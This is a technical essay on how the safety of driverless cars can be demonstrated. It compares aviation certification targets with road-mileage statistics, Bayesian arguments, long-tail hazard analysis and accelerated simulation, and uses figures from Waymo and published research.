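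A driverless taxi fleet is closer to an airline than private cars are, because one company owns the cars, cleans the sensors and updates the software. Bauranov, who used to work in aviation safety research, thinks such a fleet can operate with a discipline that would be impossible in ordinary driving. This advantage weakens once companies sell driverless cars to private owners, as Tesla is starting to do with the Cybercab.

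### One in a billion

Aviation's best-known safety figure is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which covers large passenger aircraft, defines a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such "failure condition" (the loss of all flight controls, for example) must have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. There must also be no single failure that could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

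The target of one failure per billion flight hours comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking the combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

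Engineers reach such low failure rates by combining redundant parts. Suppose a flight-control system has two computers, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing the aircraft is one in 10 billion per hour, well within the target. Now suppose one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both computers, such as a lightning strike or the same mistake in their software. Both will then fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the target rate.

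In a fleet of driverless cars, a common-cause failure is a single fault that makes many cars fail in the same way. Adding more cars with the same software gives no protection against it. Aircraft safety assessments have to look for such failures specifically.

### Why learned perception does not fit

Software failure rates are hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes trouble whenever the wrong inputs arrive. Testing cannot establish the rate either, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to accumulate a billion hours.

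The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and allows manufacturers to use "development assurance" instead. For software, the usual standard is DO-178. Engineers write down what the software must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, write code to meet them, and test the code against each one. They must be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. The process is stricter for software whose failure could do more harm. At the strictest level, tests must show that each condition in each decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. This process provides good evidence that the engineers worked carefully, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails.

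A neural network that recognises pedestrians breaks this chain near the beginning. Nobody can write a complete description of what pedestrians look like, since they may be carrying a ladder, kneeling to tie a shoe or wearing a costume. Developers instead train the network on many labelled examples, adjusting millions of internal numbers until its answers are mostly right. None of those numbers corresponds to a requirement. Testing the code helps little, because the program that runs the network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions. A single image runs nearly all of that code, whether or not the network finds the pedestrian.

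The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes the same point about requirements in a paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA 2026). It adds that regulators cannot judge such a model apart from its training data, and that the model's performance may change when its surroundings do. Backups are also difficult because two networks trained on similar pictures may both miss the same unusual pedestrian. Engineers therefore cannot simply multiply the networks' error rates, as they would for two independent pumps.

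Aviation has worked for years on standards for AI without finishing them. In 2019 SAE International, which also wrote the levels of driving automation, formed a joint committee with EUROCAE, a European body that sets standards for aviation equipment. The committee first produced SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyses why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish a standard for machine learning in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. EASA has meanwhile proposed its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can trace.

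Driverless cars already depend on machine learning, which aviation has no finished method of approving. Their makers therefore cannot borrow aviation's safety argument and need other evidence, above all records of how the cars perform on the road. The lack of an approval method in aviation does not make the cars unsafe. Steven Shladover, the Berkeley researcher who forecast Level 5 for 2075, argues in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that driving software should not depend entirely on machine learning and should include explicit rules that limit what the learned parts can do.

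### Comparing the target with human drivers

Shladover also calculates that US drivers have one fatal crash for every 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash for every 61,000 hours. He thinks it would be extremely difficult to make complex software run that long between failures, especially in an affordable, mass-produced car.

The aviation figure of a billion hours is nearly 280 times Shladover's 3.6 million, but the two measure different things. Shladover's is based on actual crashes from every cause, including drink, ice and worn tyres. The aviation figure is a prediction, made before an aircraft enters service, about one type of equipment failure. The British limit for all aircraft systems together, one per 10 million hours, is a closer match and is only about three times stricter than the human record. Even this comparison is between the loss of an airliner, perhaps with 200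 people on board, and a crash that usually kills one person.

The human figure also doesn't measure how often drivers make mistakes. Advocates of driverless cars often cite the US road safety regulator's statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, objects to this in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She says the regulator meant only that the driver's error was the last event in a chain, which might also include bad lighting or poor road design. Replacing the driver leaves those other causes in place and adds programmers' mistakes, which Cummings expects to multiply as software grows more complex.

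The aviation target would also allow many more failures among cars, because they spend far more hours in use. The FAA intends "one in a billion" per hour to describe a failure that nobody expects during the whole service life of an aircraft type. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 110 billion hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. If every car in the country met the aviation target, a single failure condition would still occur about 110 times a year. With 100 such conditions, there would be 11,000 catastrophic failures a year.

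### Where flight is harder

A car has a major advantage over an airliner because it can usually stop. An airliner over the Atlantic may be hours from a runway, so its critical systems have to keep working after a failure until it lands. A car's backups need to work only for the seconds or minutes it takes to pull over, so they can be simpler and cheaper. However, stopping helps only when the car detects that something is wrong, and it may not brake if its software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

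Cars can also survive small mistakes. "There is no such thing as a fender-bender between aircraft," Jack Langelaan, who studies autonomous flight at Penn State, told Aerospace America. Car companies can learn from many minor collisions, whereas aviation has to learn more from near misses. The magazine asked researchers whether cars or aircraft would be harder to automate, and they declined to choose.

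The best-known accident involving flight automation is Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009, it was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked more than one of its speed sensors at about the same time, so having spares did not help. The autopilot disengaged, and the crew had to take over an aircraft that was still flyable. They mistakenly held it in a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and it fell into the sea just over four minutes after the autopilot disengaged. All 228 people on board died. The crew were professionals and had more than 100 times as long to respond as the drivers in the head-on example, but they still did not work out what was happening.

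This accident suggests that a person makes a poor backup for automation that rarely fails, which is an argument for cars that need no backup driver. But it also shows why the success of autopilots is weak evidence for such cars, because airliners still carry two pilots and nobody has shown that an airliner could handle every failure without them.

In other accidents, people and automation worked against each other. When US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds had disabled both engines, the pilots tried to raise the nose just before touchdown. According to the National Academies' *Driverless Motor Vehicles Not Yet Ready for Prime Time*, a feature meant to smooth out an unwanted oscillation stopped them from raising it as far as they wanted, so the aircraft hit the water harder. Its designers had not planned for a landing on a river without engines, aviation's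 equivalent of a long-tail event. At Überlingen in Germany in 2002, two aircraft collided after the crew of one did the opposite of what their TCAS instruction required.

People can be too quick to blame automation, though. Casner, Hutchins and Norman originally wrote that the crew of an Airbus A320 had struggled with its automation for control before the plane flew into trees at an air show in Habsheim, France, in 1988. They withdrew the claim after John Lauber, a former member of the US accident investigation board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees.

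Aviation may be furthest ahead of self-driving cars in how it responds to accidents. Investigators spent two years looking for the wreckage of Flight 447, at an estimated cost of $40 million. According to Bauranov, airline pilots around the world then had to train for high-altitude stalls, Airbus replaced the speed sensors on all its A330s and A340s, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions. No US regulator can yet order every robotaxi company to check for a fault found in a competitor's cars. Such checks should be far easier than for aircraft, because the cars record what their sensors detect and a company can send a software fix to its whole fleet at once.

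## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Driverless cars cannot use aviation's safety argument, so the obvious alternative is to drive them on real roads and count what goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety*, a report for the US policy research organisation RAND, that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they are safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

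### From a clean record to a maximum death rate

Suppose a car has a constant death rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

A clean record is evidence against a given death rate if a car with that rate would probably have had a death by then. For 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Writing C for the confidence level and solving for the distance gives:

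n = −ln(1 − C) / r

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A statistical shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on the death rate at 3 divided by n after n miles without a death. Thirty million miles without a death therefore rule out a rate above 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. That is too few miles to rule out any lower rate, even if the cars are perfect.

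The required distance depends on the confidence level and the benchmark. It falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rises to 423 million at 99%. At 95% confidence, it would be 193 million miles with Arizona's death rate of 1.55 in early 2026 as the benchmark, but 611 million with Massachusetts's 0.49.

"95% confidence" means that a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would fail the test 19 times out of 20. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than a human driver.

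### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

A record with no deaths is the best case, but a large fleet will eventually have some. So Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's failure rate to within 20%, and how many to prove that the rate was 20% lower than the human rate. They answered each question for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. The times in brackets are for the same 100 cars.

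| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The fleet's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
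| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Measuring a fleet's death rate takes billions of miles because the number of deaths varies randomly. If a fleet averages 100 deaths over some distance, the actual number will typically differ from that by about 10, the square root of 100. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

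Proving an improvement means telling two such averages apart. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would average 43. The fleet's number typically varies by six or seven, so with a gap of 11 it passes the test only if its luck is average or better, a chance of about 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, over which the gap is 25 deaths and the typical variation is 10. Smaller improvements take many more miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock estimate 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement, a distance they call "almost ludicrous".

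Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the human death rate is fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars protected people better in a crash. A fleet might therefore beat the human rate for one year but not the lower rate for a later year.

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure for a 100-car fleet "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test-driving could justify letting cars onto the roads in large numbers, whereas Jones's 100,000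 cars would already be there. Strigini compared this with aviation, where regulators can see in retrospect that most airliner types have been safe, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

Both are right, but about different questions. A large fleet can eventually measure its death rate, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

### What 271.3 million miles can show about deaths

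Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. If there were no qualifying deaths in those miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about level with human drivers. With one qualifying death the bound would be 1.7, and with two it would be 2.3. (The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 for one death and 6.3 for two.)

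These bounds are not estimates of the actual rate. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles would be a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate. But a fleet with a true rate of 2.3 would have a 5% chance of recording two deaths or fewer, so the record could not rule out that rate.

One or two deaths make a large difference, so it matters which ones researchers count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. Waymo's total covers five other metropolitan areas through June, so it excludes his death, but a similar death within that total's scope would raise the bound by more than half if researchers counted it.

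Comparing Waymo's deaths per mile with the national rate also makes its cars look somewhat worse than they are. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of every vehicle on the road. If someone dies in a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car, Waymo's rate includes the whole death but divides it by Waymo's miles alone. Waymo notes that the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so its benchmark is the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes.

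Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. But its cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, while its figures imply that human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide.

Deaths may have fallen by a similar proportion, since deaths and serious injuries both usually result from violent impacts. But we can infer this only if deaths make up the same share of serious crashes for software as for people. A fleet that rarely crashed, but failed to brake at all when it did, could cause few serious injuries and still kill a relatively large number of people.

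Suppose Waymo has cut the death rate by 80%, roughly its reduction in injury crashes. At 275 million miles, it could show that its death rate is below the 2013 human rate only if it had no deaths, and the chance of that would be 55%. At 580 million miles, it could show this with up to two deaths, and the chance of having that few would be 87%.

Waymo could soon cover that distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in its four largest areas by the end of 2025. Six months later, it had driven 262.7 million in the same areas. At that pace it would pass 580 million early in 2028, but it would take about 60 years to reach Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion.

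### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that every mile repeats the same experiment. The car must stay the same and be used in the same way on the same roads, and a failure in one mile must not make a failure in another more likely. Strigini accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the formula useful, because a claim that fails even under these ideal conditions is certainly too strong.

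Waymo's software changes over time, but the company combines the miles from all its releases because, it says, splitting them would leave too few for a statistical comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* distinguishes three main software versions in the 11 months to April 2026, when Waymo drove an estimated 116 million miles in four areas. If each version drove a third of those miles without a death, the upper bound on the newest version's death rate would be 7.7 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate.

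Each release is often safer on average than the last, so the older miles can make the current software look worse than it is. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that any particular fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. The only way they see to become confident in a fix from the failure record is to run the software for a long time afterwards without trouble.

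Repairs also bring diminishing returns, a pattern that GM overlooked in its forecast for 2019. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a small experimental program to the failure rate that aviation demands. They found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

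The roads also change when a fleet enters a new city. The table gives the upper bound for each of Waymo's five areas if experience in one is no evidence about the others. The columns show the bound for zero, one or two hypothetical deaths in that area.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Bound with no deaths (per 100 million miles) | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 million | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
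| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 3.6 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 4.5 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 14 | 23 | 30 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 35 | 55 | 73 |

Treating the cities as unrelated is too strict, because a car that stops for pedestrians in Phoenix will probably stop for them in Atlanta, but combining them as if they were one city is too generous. The right answer for an Atlanta record without deaths is between 1.1 and 35, and the mileage alone is not enough to determine where.

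Common-cause failures violate the assumption that failures are independent. If a thousand cars receive the same faulty update on the same night, their miles that night are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If fatal failures came in clusters averaging three deaths, a clean record that limited the rate of clusters to 1.1 per 100 million miles would limit the rate of deaths only to 3.3. Hazards are also unevenly spread, so a fleet can drive a long way without meeting some of them.

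Because deaths are rare, a developer might instead count something more common, such as the times a safety driver takes control during testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, advise against using these takeovers (or "disengagements") as a measure of safety. Some drivers intervene when there is no danger, and others miss a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, its driver may intervene less simply because they are paying less attention. A company judged on this number would also have an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of risk.

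### What evidence from before deployment can add

Kalra and Paddock's formula uses only the miles driven. But a company designs, checks and simulates its car before putting it on public roads, and Bayesian statistics can include that evidence. The method starts with a probability that the car is safe (the "prior") and revises it as the miles come in.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how little a clean record proves by itself. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running as long again without failing. After 271 million miles without a death, such an observer would give even odds on another 271 million without one. To reach much stronger conclusions, the observer has to start with strong beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after 1,000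 hours of testing essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied this reasoning to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Few engineers could honestly state a probability for every possible death rate, so the method requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence, before road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. It then makes the most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief, placing the remaining 10% of the probability on a death rate barely above the human one, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one.

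The engineers' starting odds are therefore 9 to 1 that the car is safe. For 95% confidence they need odds of 19 to 1, which are 2.1 times higher. A car at the human death rate would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while one 100 times safer would almost certainly do it. Driving that far without a death is thus enough to raise the odds to 19 to 1, and it takes a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

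If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, their odds are 1 to 9 and must rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. If they start with even odds, the same calculation gives 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The saving therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping the car, without relying on machine learning. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods and check how often similar systems verified the same way turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

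This is a sensible design, but 90% is a high figure to expect from it. For an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. No company has built ten driverless systems and shown that each was 100 times safer than human drivers.

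The method also requires many more miles after a death. For a goal of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, which is stricter than the human rate, and 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles with no deaths. With one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion. The increase is so large because the death changes the method's most pessimistic assumption. The engineers' belief in a very safe car now has to include the possibility that it is nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect car would almost never have killed anyone. A more conventional Bayesian calculation gives 1.15 billion miles for the same case, so part of the increase comes from the method's caution rather than the evidence.

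Zhao and colleagues extended the method to new releases and new cities, as a compromise between combining all the miles and starting the count again. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version drove. The old version's record cannot remove the remaining 20% doubt, which is about whether the new version is worse.

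For a company that releases software several times a year, comparing versions is therefore at least as important as total mileage. A developer could reach 99% confidence only with good evidence that a change had not made anything worse, for example from replaying recorded drives or repeating a large set of tests.

Records also need to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene when a car's planned path looks dangerous. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They found that a log that records failures but not their kind can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously.

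Salako and Muhammad also describe earlier work on introducing cars in stages. A company starts with few cars, so that the total risk is small while little is known, and adds more as safe miles accumulate. Early on, the company only has to show that the cars have a good chance of getting through the next stage safely, not prove a death rate for all future driving. This is much easier to support, but it still depends on what the company had reason to believe before the first car went out. In a 2025 summary, after three decades of work on the problem, Strigini wrote that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

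## How rare situations are distributed, and what simulation can add

Road testing uncovers dangerous situations one at a time, so the number of kinds matters as well as how often they occur. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that there may be too many kinds for companies to fix one by one.

### Ten hazards or ten thousand

Suppose two cars each meet a dangerous situation ten times per million miles. Car A faces ten kinds of hazard, each occurring once per million miles, while car B faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Fixing ten kinds of hazard would remove all of car A's risk but only 0.1% of car B's.

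Car B's hazards are also much harder to find. In 10 million miles, a fleet would almost certainly meet all ten of car A's hazards but only about 100 of car B's. In 271.3 million miles, Waymo's driverless total to June 2026, it would meet about 2,400 of car B's 10,000. Even if engineers permanently fixed each hazard the first time it appeared, they would remove only 24% of car B's risk over that distance.

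Car B is a simplified case of the long tail, which Koopman also calls a heavy tail. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that when the supply of faults is almost endless, removing even many of them does little for safety. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A million lottery tickets probably won't include a top prize, so a model trained on their results would miss the outcome that matters most.

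Many rare cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. Thirty ordinary features of a street can form 4,060 groups of three, and a few of those groups may call for a different response.

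The weak point in the argument is how to count hazards. If engineers teach a car to recognise any hand-held sign, they may fix hundreds of variants at once. Car B would be much easier to repair if its 10,000 hazards fell into 50 families and one fix covered each family. Koopman agrees that generalising from observed cases to whole classes will help. But he doubts that retraining always works even on a known problem, and cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. The difficulty of repair therefore depends heavily on how far each fix generalises, which nobody has measured across a whole fleet's hazards.

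### Measurements of the tail

For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for hard scenarios such as roadworks, debris and vehicles cutting in. Their software kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the total. The resulting public dataset has 4,021 clips of up to 20 seconds, from cities that Waymo does not name.

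A person who drove 12,000 miles a year on the same roads would cover three or four such miles. These scenarios are therefore far more common than car B's hazards, and most of them end safely. The search also relied on Waymo's software to label objects and movements, so it may have missed scenes that the software labeled incorrectly.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how unpredictably vehicles speed up, brake and move sideways. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the likely spread (the standard deviation) around that prediction. They then divided each prediction error by its predicted spread. If δ is the share of errors larger than σ spreads, their formula is:

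σ = a(δ^k − 1)

Here a sets the scale, and k sets how slowly large errors become rare. For Waymo's cars, a is about 4.1 and k is about −0.23. By this formula, 3% of errors exceed five spreads and 0.5% exceed ten, so errors above ten spreads are about seven times rarer than errors above five. On a bell curve, they would be more than 10 quadrillion times rarer.

The formula fits the data well on average, but the evidence that it covers automated cars is limited. The human driving data come from German motorways, US junctions and a Chinese freeway. Of the nine datasets labelled as automated driving, seven record adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature. Only the two from Waymo and Argoverse 2 record self-driving cars.

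Chen and colleagues found that a bell curve underestimated the share of errors above five spreads by a factor of about 71,000 on average. That implies about 4% of the readings were this extreme, far too many to be near-crashes. The network probably often predicted too small a spread. The result is still a good reason not to use bell curves in traffic simulators, and Chen and colleagues report realistic crash rates from a simulator that used their formula. But the result describes how widely familiar movements vary, so it cannot show whether real cars resemble car A or car B.

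### Miles per disengagement

For years, the most widely quoted measure of progress was "miles per disengagement", the miles driven divided by the number of disengagements reported. The data came from California, where companies testing automated cars had to report every disengagement caused by a software failure or a safety concern. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, used the 2021 reports to estimate that existing cars had about one disengagement per 50,000 miles.

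Miles per disengagement was misleading partly because common problems dominate it. Suppose car B's safety driver takes over 1,000 times per million miles for ordinary reasons, such as hesitation at junctions, and ten times for rare hazards. If engineers then remove nine-tenths of the ordinary problems, the figure rises from 990 miles to about 9,100. The car appears to have improved ninefold, but the driver still has to take over for rare hazards just as often.

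Companies also chose where to test and decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that moved its tests from quiet suburbs to a busy city centre could look worse while learning more. Rankings were also unreliable when companies reported few disengagements. For one disengagement in 50,000 miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 2 million miles to one per 9,000.

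A company can still use the figure to compare two versions of its software on the same routes, if its drivers follow the same rules for taking over. But the figure is a poor guide to when the safety driver can leave the car, because that depends on the rare hazards and how badly each would have ended.

### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu, of the University of Michigan, and Shuo Feng, of Tsinghua University, argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the problem is difficult because dangerous events are rare and each depends on a huge number of variables, including weather, road layout and the behaviour of other people. They call this the "curse of rarity". They think the long tail is the wrong way to frame the problem, because the shape of the distribution is not essential.

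The rarity of dangerous situations affects training as well as testing. Developers train a neural network on batches of examples. The training software calculates how each example should change the network's internal numbers, then applies the average change. If only one example in a million involves danger, nearly all the changes have nothing to do with safety. These unrelated changes may cancel out on average, but their random variation hides the changes that come from the dangerous examples.

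Liu and Feng prove a lower limit on this effect. If a share p of the examples is dangerous, the variance of the average push is at least 1/p times what it would be if the software ignored the ordinary examples. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times larger. The proof assumes that the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that their individual pushes are typically as large as those from the dangerous ones. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold mainly at the start of training, so the factor of a million would not apply throughout.

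The problem also gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. Standard methods for training on unbalanced data usually work when common examples outnumber rare ones by up to 1,000 to one. Liu and Feng put the ratio for dangerous driving events at more than a million to one.

Liu and Feng's argument is compatible with Koopman's. A single hazard that occurs once in a billion miles is hard to learn about, but engineers who know of it can fix it. With 10,000 such hazards, the number of repairs becomes a problem too. Neither argument shows that safe driverless service is impossible. Liu and Feng wrote in 2024 that no Level 4 cars were commercially available, but Waymo had been carrying the public without drivers since 2020.

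### Making danger common in simulation

A simulator can make dangerous encounters far more frequent than on the road. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues let the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time but trained them to make a dangerous manoeuvre at a few chosen moments. The software then corrects the results for how unlikely each manoeuvre would be in real traffic. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

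Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its true crash rate is one per million encounters. The accelerated simulator makes the cut-in happen in one of every ten encounters, which is 10,000 times the real rate, so each resulting crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash.

| | Ordinary simulation | Accelerated simulation |
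|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Dangerous cut-ins | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated crashes per million encounters | 1 | 1 |

Both simulations give the right answer with the same precision, since each records about 100 crashes, but the accelerated one needs only a ten-thousandth as many encounters.

The example is easy because it changes only one event. If the simulator changes many events in one run, it has to multiply their weights, and a few runs with unusually large weights can dominate the result. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For this reason, most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with few other road users.

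In 2023 Feng, Liu and colleagues published a way round this in *Nature*. They used dense deep reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's research centre for automated vehicles, the team removed the long stretches in which everybody behaves as expected and trained the surrounding vehicles only on the dangerous moments. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team also tried it on a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic.

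At those speeds, 2,750 to 275,000 simulated miles could provide as much statistical evidence as 275 million miles of driving. However, the estimate is only as good as the real-world frequencies used to set the weights. If dangerous cut-ins happen twice as often on the road as the simulator's designers believe, the estimate will be half the true rate. Designers know these frequencies least well because data on dangerous behaviour are scarce. The simulated sensors and road users also have to respond realistically, and running more encounters does not correct a mistake in either.

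### Road works

Road works are a good test of these ideas because they combine several rare things. They contain unusual objects, such as cones and temporary signs, and their layout may contradict the car's map. The right behaviour is unusual too, since a driver may have to cross a double yellow line to follow the cones. A car could detect every cone and still fail if it didn't understand that the cones marked the edge of a new lane. Waymo's cars have driven into active closures, most recently in November 2026.

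*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 4,244 road-works scenes in 17 US cities from ordinary dashcam videos. About half were suitable for a closed-loop test, in which the software controls a simulated car and has to deal with the consequences of its decisions. Each planner received a map and the positions of surrounding objects, so the test did not cover perception. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for tests in which the other vehicles could react to the car.

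| Planner | Type | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 31.3 | 39.1% |
| Pluto | Learned | 40.3 | 6.8% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.7 | 1.8% |
| Pluto with safety rules | Hybrid | 59.7 | 1.6% |

The learned planners had trained on a million samples of other driving and got no further training on these scenes. Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and often crashed, while PlanTF crashed less but made little progress. The hybrid planner scored best, though still poorly. Its lead over the others fits Steven Shladover's advice to put explicit limits on learned software.

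The road layout caused most of the planners' difficulty. Removing the moving traffic hardly changed their scores, but every planner did better when the simulator let it use any mapped lane instead of only the lanes the human driver had used. Pluto and PDM-Closed tend to follow the centre of the mapped lane, which works on an ordinary street but is wrong when cones lead out of that lane. These are research planners, so their scores do not measure how commercial driverless taxis handle road works.

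In a separate test of software that turns camera images directly into a path, extra training on the scenes reduced the sideways error by 65%. The test only compared predicted paths with the ones human drivers had taken, so it did not show whether the car would have got through the scenes.

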